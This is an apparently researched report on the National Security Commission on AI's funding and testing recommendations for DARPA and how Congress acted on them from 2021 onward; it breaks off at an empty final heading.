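# The National Security Commission on AI's recommendations for DARPA

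## DARPA and the Commission before March 2021

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a temporary body to advise on how the United States should develop artificial intelligence (AI) for its security and defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report in March 2021, the Commission asked for more money for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to do high-risk research for the US military. Separately, it asked for a large effort to make AI systems trustworthy. By then, DARPA was already spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI, and the Commission had been sending Congress proposals for the agency since March 2020.

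### How DARPA works and gets its money

DARPA dates from 1958 and runs no laboratories of its own. It relies on about a hundred program managers, who come from universities, companies and other parts of government and usually stay for three to five years. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes the agency as a flat organization, and DARPA credits its successes to its program managers and its way of funding research. A manager proposes a program around a technical problem, wins the leadership's approval and publishes a call for proposals. The manager then picks teams from universities, companies and government laboratories and pays them in phases. A team that misses its targets can lose its funding between phases. The program ends after about four years. If the research has worked, an armed service or a company has to take it up, because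 DARPA does not buy or maintain equipment for the forces.

A bigger DARPA budget funds more programs, but a new subject gets attention only when a manager designs a program around it. In July 2018 the deputy secretary of defense approved a reorganization that placed DARPA under the Pentagon's research chief, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Recommendations to that office could therefore affect DARPA without mentioning it.

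DARPA's funding request is part of the Pentagon's budget request, which the President normally sends to Congress in February for the fiscal year (FY) that begins on October 1. The armed services committees then write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and suggests spending levels. Only a separate law, written by the appropriations committees, provides money, so Congress can authorize a sum that DARPA never receives. A recommended amount is even harder to trace when it is meant for a program without its own budget line. For example, DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI), a group of research programs on new kinds of microchips and chip design, drew on several lines.

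### AI Next and Explainable AI

DARPA announced its AI Next campaign in September 2018, with a budget of $2 billion over five years. The agency divides the history of AI into three waves. Experts wrote the rules by hand in the first, and programs learned statistical patterns from data in the second. The Commission's *Interim Report* (2019) explained that in the third wave, which was still to come, machines would reason from context and work as partners with people. AI Next aimed to bring about that third wave and to make existing machine learning more reliable and more resistant to attack, while reducing the data and power it needs.

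The campaign's $2 billion covered existing programs as well as new ones, so not all of it was new money. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $400 million a year, about the size of the AI budget DARPA already had. DARPA requested $459 million for AI in FY2021, $50 million more than the year before, according to the Commission's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020).

One existing program, Explainable AI, ran from 2017 to 2021. A neural network's label for a photograph comes with no explanation, and DARPA wanted systems whose users could tell when to rely on them. Eleven teams built such systems, while a group at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams worked on sorting images, video and text, and others worked on simulated robots and vehicles that learn by trial and error. Their explanations included heat maps of the parts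 of a picture that had most affected the answer, sentences in plain English, and simpler models that imitated the network.

The teams then tested these explanations on users. Typically, some people saw only the AI's answers and others also saw the explanations. The researchers measured how satisfied people were, how well they could predict what the system would do, how well they performed the task, and whether they trusted the system when trust was warranted. About 12,700 people took part, most of them online and without supervision.

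David Gunning, who had managed the program, reviewed the results with several colleagues in 2021. People preferred systems that came with explanations. The explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and explanations that took a lot of effort to read could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. Of these findings, the preference for explanations is the weakest evidence of trustworthiness, because users can like an explanation of a wrong answer.

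DARPA also had programs on manipulated media and on adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs or alters training data to make an AI system fail.

### The Commission and its critics

Congress created the Commission in section 1051 of the FY2019 NDAA to consider how to advance AI and related technologies for the country's security and defense needs. According to the Commission's *Final Report*, the mandate included competitiveness, basic research, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners, who began work in March 2019 with Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair.

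Four other members held senior posts at large technology companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a leading scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud division. Critics objected that these executives were advising the government on how much to spend on AI when their companies stood to gain from more spending. The objection applies most strongly to proposals that would have the government rent computing power, such as the shared research cloud that the Commission put forward in 2020. It applies less to DARPA, whose AI money goes largely to research teams. Two members had a closer interest in DARPA's spending, though critics of the big technology companies tend to overlook them: Kenneth Ford headed the Florida institute that took part in Explainable AI, and William Mark was an executive at SRI International, a research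 institute that also had a team in the program. These interests don't show that the advice was wrong, but they are a reason to examine the argument for each sum the Commission recommended.

The Commission at first held its meetings in private. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, sued for the Commission's records and for access to its meetings. A federal judge ruled that December that the Commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it also had to follow the law that opens the meetings of federal advisory committees to the public.

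The Commission describes transparency as one of its two guiding principles. It reports holding five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, answering more than two dozen information requests, releasing more than 2,500 pages and posting more than 700 pages of draft material for comment. These figures mainly cover the later part of its life. The first public plenary took place in July 2020, the month after EPIC's second victory.

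### The interim report and the memos of 2020

In its interim report of November 2019, the Commission gave no dollar figures of its own, but it judged that federal AI research needed several times its current funding. It cited AI Next as an example of a large initiative that was a step in the right direction. It was less satisfied with research on reliability, observing that very little AI research went toward defending systems against adversarial attack, although military and intelligence systems would need to be more robust than commercial products usually are. It called for fundamental research into the science of validating AI, and for work on digital forensics as faked video became harder to detect.

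The Commission began to issue recommendations every quarter because its final report was more than a year away and budget decisions would be made sooner. In its first memo, in March 2020, it focused on civilian agencies and asked Congress to double their AI research funding to about $2 billion. It thought the Pentagon's planned increases were probably too small to keep a lead over competitors, but it wanted more time before proposing a figure for defense AI research. It therefore recommended no general increase for DARPA in this memo.

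The Commission asked for a budget of $500 million for DARPA's chip research program, the Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI), which was then spending about $250–300 million a year. It noted that DARPA's requests for ERI-related programs had fallen since FY2019, even though the agency's overall FY2021 request was 13 percent above the FY2019 level. Chipmakers were approaching the physical limits of shrinking transistors, and the Commission doubted that companies would pay for the long-term research needed to overcome them. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had already recommended $450 million in 2018. The Commission also wanted $2 million more for DARPA's Young Faculty Award, which supports early-career researchers, to fund additional AI projects.

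The Commission specified that existing defense funds should pay for its defense proposals. An extra $200–250 million for the ERI would therefore have had to come from other defense spending, which the Commission did not identify.

The Commission included testing in a list of six research areas that it wanted both defense and civilian agencies to favor. One area was testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. Another was robust machine learning, which covers methods that keep working under adverse conditions and ways to measure how vulnerable a system is. The Commission did not propose a funding amount for either area, but it did propose $50 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, partly for nationwide AI testing standards.

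The second memo, of July 2020, went much further on testing. The Pentagon traditionally tests a system near the end of its development. In the *Second Quarter Recommendations*, the Commission argued that this does not suit AI, since it is hard to vouch for a system's behavior in situations its builders did not foresee, and a system that changes has to be tested again. It made three recommendations:

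- A common testing framework for the whole department, which an office of the secretary's choosing would complete within six months. It would cover how to write requirements that someone can test, how to measure robustness and resistance to attack, and when a new use calls for a new evaluation.
- A shared set of tools for building test beds, including simulations and mixtures of simulated and live testing.
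- Test beds at outside research centers, where the Pentagon could try out commercial AI products and learn what they lacked for military use.

The Commission addressed all three to the Pentagon's leadership. They dealt mostly with how to test systems that were about to enter service, whereas DARPA did earlier-stage research to find methods that did not yet exist. The Commission acknowledged that many of the test methods the Pentagon would need still required significant research.

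### Outside advice and the last steps

While the Commission was preparing its third memo, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). The two nonprofits and the university research center, which study the dangers of advanced technology, worried that political and military incentives would favor speed over safety. They asked the Pentagon to reward practices such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and to make AI safety standards part of its purchasing.

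The three organizations disagreed most sharply with the Commission over testing. In the interim report, the Commission had warned against letting "technical hurdles" become an excuse for inaction. The organizations replied that fielding autonomous systems too early raised the risk of failure, and that the Pentagon should allow expedited review only in rare and specific circumstances. They wrote that tests should account for tail risks, which are unlikely but catastrophic failures, such as an unintended escalation of a conflict. They were especially concerned about interactions between AI systems, and wanted an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office to review the testing process periodically.

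They also asked for more federal money for safety research, without naming a sum. They proposed distributing it through the National Science Foundation's AI institutes and a Pentagon program of grants to university teams, with no role for DARPA.

The third memo, *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), followed in October with 66 recommendations. In it, the Commission asked Congress to add $75 million to DARPA's budget for an AI grand challenge. The contest would follow the model of the agency's 2004 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that sped up the technology behind today's self-driving cars. It would aim at third-wave AI and serve some public good. The Commission's example was a system that would combine aerial and satellite images in the first 24 hours after a hurricane to guide rescuers. The Commission expected the money to support about ten teams for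 five years, or no more than $1.5 million per team per year. It also wanted rules that would keep contestants from winning through shallow tricks.

Another proposal, the AI Catalyst Initiative, would pair military users with private researchers for several years at a time and cost $100–250 million. The Commission left open whether DARPA or the armed services should run it, and listed the money under the Pentagon's research chief. Neither the initiative nor the challenge was an AI safety program, although one of the challenge's five suggested themes included systems that can quantify their own uncertainty.

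Congress acted on some of the Commission's recommendations before the final report appeared, through the FY2021 NDAA, which became law on January 1, 2021. The Commission later wrote that Congress had adopted "a number of" its recommendations in the law, without saying which, but several are easy to match. Congress set up a task force to plan the shared research cloud, permitted a high-level Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology, and put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for applying AI, under the deputy secretary of defense. It also told the Pentagon to assess whether it had the expertise to buy AI that was ethically and responsibly developed.

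The act also authorized incentives for chip manufacturing. The Commission endorsed these incentives in October, after amendments had already added them to both the House and Senate versions of the bill, so its endorsement cannot be why they were added.

None of these measures was among the Commission's requests for DARPA. Its cost estimates for the grand challenge and the Catalyst Initiative were for FY2022, the year after the one this act covered, and the larger ERI budget required an appropriation or a Pentagon decision to move money. Later in January, the Commission published a draft of its final report and discussed it in public, then revised it before approving it on March 1.

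## What the March 2021 report asked for

The Commission's final report runs to about 750 pages. It contains sixteen chapters, detailed plans for carrying out most of them, draft legislation and a table of costs. Three lines in the cost table name DARPA. Two would pay for AI research, and the third, which would receive more than nine-tenths of the money, would pay for research on chips. The Commission dealt with the trustworthiness of AI mainly in a separate chapter, whose recommendations were mostly for other parts of the government.

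### The three lines that name DARPA

The amounts come from the Commission's *Funding Recommendation Table*, which is Appendix E of the report:

| Purpose | FY2022 | FY2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Media authentication, and detecting, attributing and disrupting disinformation | $60–80 million | $300–400 million |
| AI-enabled cyber defense | $20 million | $100 million |
| Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI) | $400 million | $5 billion |
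| Total | $480–500 million | $5.4–5.5 billion |

The Commission itself gave the five-year figure for ERI. For each AI line it gave only one figure, which according to a footnote is annual and begins in FY2022. At those rates, the AI lines would receive $400–500 million over five years, or 7–9 percent of the total. Their share in FY2022 alone would be 17–20 percent, because ERI's funding would start low and grow.

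Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) sorted the requests by agency and listed $500 million for DARPA in FY2022 and $4.6 billion in later years. The later money is all for ERI, so this tally counts the AI lines for only one year, which lowers their share to about 2 percent. The Commission's footnote supports the higher share. Both shares are approximate because the Commission called all its figures initial estimates. Federal Budget IQ put the whole package at more than $170 billion over several years and called it "aspirational" because of the limits on what Congress could spend.

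One of the table's two AI lines was for countering adversaries who use AI to deceive people, and the other was for using AI to protect computer networks. Neither was for finding out whether AI systems are reliable. The table also has no line for the $75 million contest in third-wave AI that the Commission had proposed for DARPA in October 2020.

### Disinformation and the origin of media

The report's opening chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, makes the case for the first line. The Commission expected AI to change propaganda in three ways: software could generate text and fake images, audio and video; it could profile people's beliefs to choose targets; and the ranking systems of online platforms could spread the result. A campaign could then send a different message to each of a million people.

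DARPA already had programs for detecting manipulated media, and the Commission wanted more money for them. It also wanted DARPA to extend the work to attributing campaigns (finding out who is behind them) and disrupting them, and to help other agencies use the tools in real time.

A detector looks for traces that forging software leaves in a file, but a forger with access to the detector can adjust the software until the traces disappear. Generative adversarial networks, a common method of making fakes, already work this way. One network produces fakes, a second tries to spot them, and the first learns from its failures. In its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), the Commission warned that detection technologies "may ultimately fail." It dropped those words from the final chapter but still concluded that the government also needed another approach.

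That approach was media provenance, a verifiable record of where a recording came from and how it was edited. A publisher can attach a cryptographic signature to a video, or a fragile watermark that breaks when anyone alters the file, and a viewer's software then checks it. The Commission considered this a more robust way to stop people from impersonating trusted sources. A forged news broadcast might fool every detector, but it would still lack the broadcaster's signature. A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't prove that the content is true. Many genuine recordings also carry no signature, so detection remains useful for unsigned material.

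The Commission did not divide the $60–80 million between detection and provenance. It also recommended a separate task force, under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on standards for certifying content, so DARPA would have been responsible for the research but not the standards.

DARPA's part in this plan grew between January and March. In the January draft, the Commission asked Congress to create a fund for government-wide challenges in detecting and attributing disinformation and authenticating media. The fund would encourage companies and investors to work on these problems. A "Grand Challenge" would add to DARPA's existing research and build on a deepfake detection contest that private companies had held. The passage did not put DARPA in charge of the fund.

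The final version of this recommendation drops the fund and the contest, and the government would instead pay DARPA to coordinate several research programs. The Commission also added disruption to the list of aims and made provenance part of DARPA's task, where the draft had said only that "we" would need to develop it. DARPA's usual programs pay teams as they work, rather than rewarding whoever reaches a set goal as a contest does. This suits research that is too expensive or too uncertain for a team to attempt in the hope of a prize.

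### Cyber defense

The $20 million line reflected a concern about speed. Attackers could use AI to find weaknesses in software, hide malicious code and choose victims automatically. The Commission said malware that keeps changing its form already made up more than 90 percent of malicious program files, citing a 2018 report by the security company Webroot. That figure does not measure how much AI had contributed.

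The Commission wanted national security agencies to install the sensors needed to train defensive AI on their own networks. The AI would look for unusual behavior, limit the damage from malware and share warnings at machine speed. It would have to undergo large, realistic tests and withstand attacks on itself. This last requirement is the closest that either of DARPA's AI lines comes to research on trustworthy AI. The Commission acknowledged that AI could not defend infrastructure that was insecure to begin with.

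The amount was small even compared with the other AI line, which was three to four times as large. The *Funding Recommendation Table* lists another $10 million for the Department of Homeland Security to study how to speed up adoption of such defenses.

### Chips

ERI aims to find ways to improve chips other than shrinking their transistors, such as new materials, stacked circuits, chips specialized for one kind of task, and software that makes design cheaper. The Commission had earlier argued that companies would underfund this research. In the final report, it added that progress in AI depends on the hardware it runs on, as Peterson (2021) noted in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*.

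The Commission wanted $12 billion for semiconductor research over five years: $5 billion through DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative, $4.5 billion through the Department of Energy and $2.5 billion through the National Science Foundation. It also asked for billions more for factories, chip packaging and a national semiconductor center.

The Commission asked Congress to "increase funding" for ERI and listed $400 million for FY2022, but it is unclear whether that was the initiative's whole budget or an addition to it. A total of $400 million would be $100–150 million more than ERI was spending in 2020, but less than the $500 million the Commission had requested in March 2020. An additional $400 million would bring ERI to roughly $650–700 million.

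Most of the $5 billion would come later. The Commission wanted the amounts to rise each year as "absorptive capacity" increased, meaning the ability of DARPA and its researchers to spend more money well. It did not publish a schedule, but if the amount grew by $300 million every year, the five-year total would be exactly $5 billion, with $1.6 billion in the last year. DARPA's entire budget in FY2021 was about $3.5 billion, so the request would have made chips a far larger share of the agency's work.

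### Eight billion dollars for defense AI

The Commission wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, Peterson reported. Of the Commission's requests, this one could have done the most for DARPA's AI research, but the table assigns the sum to the Department of Defense as a whole and gives no figure for DARPA.

In its January draft, the Commission wrote that additional resources should go to organizations with significant AI expertise. It listed DARPA first, followed by the research offices of the Navy, Air Force and Army and the services' own laboratories, but did not rank them or give any of them a share. DARPA's AI request for FY2021 was $459 million, about 30 percent of the $1.5 billion. The same proportion of $8 billion would be about $2.4 billion a year, many times the $80–100 million in the two AI lines. This is only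 an illustration, and the two figures may not count exactly the same research.

It is also unclear when the $8 billion would begin. The table's general footnote puts the start in FY2022, and Federal Budget IQ entered the amount in that year. But a gradual rise to 2025 fits better with a program that began at $1.5 billion.

Along with this target, the draft recommended that the Pentagon spend at least 3.4 percent of its budget on science and technology. The Defense Science Board had based that figure on typical practice in the private sector. The actual share was about 3 percent, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). On a defense budget of roughly $700 billion, the difference is about $2.8 billion a year, less than half the $6.5 billion that the AI target would add. The rest of the AI increase would have to come from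 later stages of development, which the Pentagon budgets separately, or from other research.

The Commission noted in the draft that defense leaders expected flat or declining budgets. It told the Pentagon to retire older systems poorly suited to a war fought with AI, and left the department to choose which ones.

The Commission admired DARPA's methods and wanted a civilian agency to use them. It proposed a National Technology Foundation whose budget would reach $20 billion in FY2026, with none of that money going to DARPA itself. The foundation would spend part of its budget through a unit modeled on DARPA, with independent program managers (Commission, 2021).

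### Justified confidence

Chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, covers trustworthiness. The Commission argued that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them.

The term "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence." People need such grounds before they depend on a system, and they need stronger grounds the more they depend on it, so a program that sorts invoices needs less evidence than one that helps select targets. The definition also separates confidence from its justification, since an operator may trust a system completely without good evidence that it works. The Commission did not say how much evidence would be enough in each case, and left that judgment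 to the people in charge of using the system.

The report made recommendations in five areas. The first was robustness and reliability. AI systems that recognize objects can fail abruptly outside the conditions they handle well, and those limits are hard to predict. The Commission wanted more federal research on making AI secure, robust and easier to interpret. It also wanted engineers to limit the damage when a component fails. Each AI component would check its inputs and outputs, while the larger system monitored for anomalies.

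The second area was how people and AI work together. People trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others, and may not know when to take over. The Commission proposed a long-term research effort through "national security research labs," a phrase that does not obviously include DARPA, which has no laboratories of its own.

Third, the Commission called for "an entirely new type of TEVV" (test and evaluation, verification and validation), having argued in 2020 that the Pentagon's usual testing did not suit AI. Engineers can usually test a conventional machine at selected points within its operating limits and expect similar behavior in between. That inference is much weaker for a system that has learned from examples, because a small change in the input can produce a very different answer. A system may also behave differently once it is working with people or other machines.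 The Commission therefore wanted developers to record the conditions of each test and the circumstances that call for a new one.

The March 2021 report asked the Pentagon to test AI continuously, and otherwise largely repeated the commission's July 2020 requests for shared testing tools and places to test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would supply standards, performance measures and tools, and keep them up to date.

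The last two areas were leadership and accountability. The Commission wanted a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency and each armed service. At the time only the Pentagon had such a post, and elsewhere staff usually did the work part-time as volunteers. The Commission also wanted agencies to monitor systems in use, keep records that auditors could examine, protect employees who raised concerns and let people appeal decisions that affected them.

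### Assurance and red teams

Two further requests in the opening chapter concerned attacks on AI systems. Both had appeared in the January draft in nearly the same words. The first was for a national AI assurance framework, under which every agency would work out how an adversary could attack its important AI systems and how to defend them. The agencies would have to consider model theft as well as adversarial attacks. As an example, the Commission offered a catalog of such attacks that Microsoft and the research organization MITRE had already published.

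The second was a set of dedicated red teams that would try to break AI systems and make them violate their rules. Few people had the necessary skills, so the Commission suggested that the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence form groups that could serve the whole government. It noted a similar 2020 proposal by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues at the consulting firm WestExec Advisors for one independent national team.

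As evidence that AI security was neglected, the Commission cited a survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and an estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research funding went toward securing AI. The survey is too small to give a reliable rate, but it is consistent with the estimate.

The Commission set aside little money for the problems it described in chapter 7. The *Funding Recommendation Table* has only one line for that chapter, $21.5 million to pay for the responsible-AI officials and two assistants for each. It has no line for robustness research, new test methods, the assurance framework, or the red teams. The nearest items are $25 million for AI test beds at NIST and $1.2 million for independent testing centers. Together, the three lines come to about $48 million a year. The Pentagon could have spent part of the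 $8 billion on making AI reliable, but the Commission did not reserve any of it for that purpose.

### NIST, the Pentagon's testers or DARPA

The published summary of chapter 7 assigns tasks to NIST and the Pentagon but none to DARPA. This choice makes sense because testing has to continue for as long as a system is in use, and DARPA's programs are temporary. Standards are useful only if many agencies and companies share them, and NIST exists to develop shared standards. An agency that has spent years promoting a technology is also poorly placed to judge whether that technology is ready. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports its results independently, and its staff know the conditions in which troops will use a system.

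The argument for DARPA starts from the Commission's observation that there was less science to explain why, when and how AI systems fail than there was for people or for other software. If the government needs an entirely new kind of testing, someone has to invent it before NIST can turn it into a standard or a tester can apply it. DARPA's way of funding research suits this problem, and the agency had relevant experience from Explainable AI and its work on adversarial attacks. It is weaker at getting its research adopted, and a new test method has no effect until a testing office uses it.

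Later events showed a risk in relying on the testers. In 2025 the operational test office was losing many of its most experienced civilian staff and support contractors, according to War on the Rocks (2025), an online defense publication. These cuts would leave fewer people to take up new methods, whoever invented them. DARPA would still not be a suitable replacement, since it does not certify equipment for service.

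The two arguments are compatible. DARPA could develop methods, NIST could turn the successful ones into standards, and the Pentagon's testers could apply them to real systems. The Commission's summary covers standards and testing in some detail. For developing methods, it recommends more federal spending on research but does not specify a lead agency or an amount.

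## What Congress did

Congress never voted on the Commission's plan as a whole. The armed services committees put some of the proposals into the yearly defense policy bill, and the appropriations committees decided separately how much money to provide. For FY2022, Congress authorized about $1 billion more for DARPA than the agency had requested but provided only about a third of that increase. Congress's large 2022 investment in chips went mainly through the Department of Commerce.

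### The hearings of 2021

Schmidt previewed the Commission's conclusions at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on February 23, 2021, a week before the final report came out. He spoke in a personal capacity but urged Congress to adopt all of the recommendations. His testimony is printed in the committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022).

Schmidt endorsed the $8 billion target for defense AI research. In a footnote to his written statement, he listed nine areas for the money, including robust AI and TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), human-AI teaming, autonomous systems and progress toward more general AI. He did not suggest how to divide the money among them.

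He also endorsed the 3.4 percent target for science and technology, but put the current share at 2.3 percent, not the 3 percent that Marine Corps Times reported. Reaching the target from 2.3 percent would add almost $8 billion a year, compared with about $2.8 billion from 3 percent.

In his statement, Schmidt mentioned DARPA only as a funder of his graduate studies. He asked for $12 billion for chip research and infrastructure but did not say that the Commission wanted $5 billion of it to go through the agency.

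The House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* records a second hearing, which two House subcommittees held jointly on March 12. Jim Langevin, who chaired one of the subcommittees, later sponsored many of the Commission's proposals.

Senate appropriators heard from DARPA on April 13. Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the defense subcommittee, worried that the new administration's overall budget would not sustain research in areas such as AI, microelectronics and hypersonic weapons, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021).

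Stefanie Tompkins, DARPA's director, did not ask for more money. When Shelby asked whether the agency was getting what it needed for hypersonics, she called the support adequate. Senator Jerry Moran asked a similar question about cybersecurity, and she said she believed those programs had the support they needed. No senator brought up the Commission's request for another $20 million a year for AI in cyber defense. Her answers are only weak evidence that DARPA had enough money, because administrations expect agency heads to defend the President's budget in public.

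### The defense acts

The FY2022 NDAA, Public Law 117-81, became law on December 27, 2021. In section 247, Congress ordered the secretary of defense to report every year on the Commission's recommendations for the department, according to *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* in ETO's AGORA database of AI laws. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* explains that the Pentagon had to say whether it intended to carry out each recommendation, and give either a plan or a reason why the recommendation was unwise or not feasible. It also had to brief Congress on its progress and on the funding. The order covered the requests for DARPA, but the Pentagon could comply without spending any more on them.

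In section 226, Congress ordered a review of the Pentagon's uses of AI, with performance measures and a report to Congress. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 226* lists the review's subjects as skill gaps, modernization, exercises, logistics and business operations. Most of these concern how well the department was adopting AI, while the Commission's requests on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) concerned whether the systems would work.

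Section 211 resembles Schmidt's proposal for a technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document. Congress ordered a science and technology strategy with priorities and investment goals, which the Pentagon must update alongside the defense strategy. The Future of Defense Task Force (2022), a bipartisan group of House Armed Services Committee members, gives the section's title as a "codification." Congress was therefore moving an existing requirement into permanent law, and the idea predated the Commission's report.

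Congress did less on testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), an early version of the bill, proposed a study of the Pentagon's test organizations and a permanent requirement for the operational test director's annual report. Neither provision has AI in its title. In the final act, Congress authorized about $240 million for the operational test account, 9 percent more than the Pentagon had requested, but this account pays for all kinds of testing.

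Three later acts contain measures close to the Commission's requests:

- **FY2023:** In the Advancing American AI Act, which became part of the NDAA, Congress ordered the White House budget office to consider the Commission's advice on responsible AI when writing guidance for federal agencies.
- **FY2024:** In section 1543, Congress ordered a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content. The Commission had dropped a similar contest from its January 2021 draft.
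- **FY2026:** In section 1533, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a team that would develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The Commission had asked for a common testing framework in July 2020, more than five years earlier.

None of the three orders increases DARPA's funding. The second and third came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made generative AI a public issue, so Congress had newer reasons to act than the Commission's report.

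### DARPA's budget

DARPA's money comes from the Pentagon's defense-wide research account, which also pays for missile defense and other agencies. For FY2022 the administration requested $25.9 billion for this account. The House voted for $30.3 billion, the Senate committee proposed $27.1 billion, and the final act authorized $28.8 billion. That was 11 percent above the request, compared with 5 percent for Pentagon research as a whole.

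One of the largest additions was $315 million for "information and communications technology," which is the name of a DARPA budget line for applied research. The money was meant to implement the Commission's recommendations, "among other activities," according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 NDAA* (2022). A Pentagon program for 5G wireless networks has a similar name, Next Generation Information Communications Technology, but it had its own request of $375 million, the American Institute of Physics reported.

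The $315 million is the best evidence that Congress tried to give DARPA money because of the Commission. It is more than three times the $80–100 million a year that the Commission wanted for DARPA's two AI lines. However, the total does not show how much Congress meant for the Commission's recommendations rather than the other activities, or whether any of it was for media authentication or cyber defense.

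The Senate committee had proposed adding more than $500 million to DARPA's budget. The *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary* gives quantum computing and university research as examples of what the money would support. The final act went further, authorizing $4.56 billion for DARPA, compared with $3.50 billion the year before, according to the Future of Defense Task Force's calculation. The task force had recommended more money for the agency and classed that recommendation as fully implemented.

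This comparison exaggerates the increase. The task force took the FY2021 figure from DARPA's budget book, which shows the money the agency had, but the FY2022 figure is an authorization. DARPA had requested about $3.5 billion for FY2022, and the appropriations act gave it about $3.9 billion. Its budget therefore grew by roughly 10 percent, not the 30 percent that the authorized figure implies.

DARPA's budget requests continued to rise, to about $4.1 billion for FY2023 and about $4.4 billion for both FY2024 and FY2025. The FY2025 request was about a quarter more than the agency's FY2021 budget, before adjusting for inflation.

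These totals cannot show whether funding for individual AI areas grew by the amounts the Commission wanted. DARPA has no budget line for media authentication or for AI-enabled cyber defense. It pays for both from larger lines that also cover other research. Additions by Congress can be just as broad. For example, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators added $70 million in one draft defense spending bill for DARPA's work on AI, cybersecurity and data analytics combined.

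DARPA's budget totals are more informative about the Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI), because the Commission requested so much money for it. If ERI's budget had grown by $300 million a year to produce the five-year total of $5 billion, it would have reached $1.3 billion in FY2025, at least $1 billion more than in 2020. DARPA's whole request for FY2025 was about $900 million above its FY2021 budget, so the agency could have kept to this schedule only by giving ERI all of that increase and cutting other research.

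### The CHIPS and Science Act

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress provided $52.7 billion, mostly for the semiconductor industry. The largest part, $39 billion, was for incentives to build and equip factories in the United States. Another $11 billion was for research and development through the Department of Commerce. Congress also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing; Schmidt had asked for 40 percent.

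The research money was close to the $12 billion the Commission had requested, but Congress sent it to Commerce instead of dividing it among DARPA and two civilian agencies. Commerce was better placed to work with manufacturers on production methods and packaging, which were nearer to the market than most of DARPA's research.

The act gave the Pentagon $2 billion over five years but created no separate fund for DARPA. The Pentagon used the money for the Microelectronics Commons, a network of regional centers that help researchers turn laboratory designs into prototypes. It chose eight centers in September 2023. The office of the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the network.

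ERI continued on DARPA's regular budget. In her 2021 testimony, Tompkins said that results from three DARPA chip programs were already moving into a Pentagon advanced-packaging project that used commercial manufacturers.

DARPA later began a second phase, ERI 2.0, with more emphasis on manufacturing. In July 2024 it awarded $840 million to the Texas Institute for Electronics, at the University of Texas at Austin, to set up a center where companies and researchers can make prototypes of three-dimensional chips. The state of Texas contributed another $552 million. DARPA's award is spread over about five years, which works out to roughly $170 million a year. This is a large sum for a single DARPA project but far below the average of $1 billion a year that the Commission wanted for ERI.

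### The $8 billion target

The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI in FY2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. This was well below the $1.5 billion that Schmidt had cited as current spending a few months earlier. The Pentagon had no fixed definition of AI spending, so the difference does not necessarily mean that it was planning a cut.

Schmidt's broad definition covered research that advances AI itself and the development of AI components for existing weapons and other systems. The choice of definition matters a lot for DARPA. Tompkins told the appropriators that more than 30 programs were trying to advance AI and that more than 60 were applying it, for example to share radio frequencies or to find and repair software flaws. An accountant could include only the first group, add the full cost of the second, or try to estimate the part of each program that was AI.

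By the Pentagon's count, AI spending fell far short of the Commission's target of $8 billion by FY2025. The department requested $1.8 billion in both FY2024 and FY2025, about twice its FY2022 request and less than a quarter of the target.

A wider count gives a very different result if it includes the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy and autonomous systems in FY2026. Most of that money was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Much of it would buy or develop the vehicles themselves, including engines and airframes, which are not AI research. Counting the whole sum toward the Commission's target would therefore be misleading, although some of the vehicles' software should count.

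Science and technology funding also remained well below the related target of 3.4 percent of the defense budget. The Future of Defense Task Force calculated that it rose from 2.1 percent in FY2021 to 2.23 percent, or $16.56 billion, in the FY2022 act. Meeting the target that year would have required a total of about $25 billion.

### How much was due to the Commission

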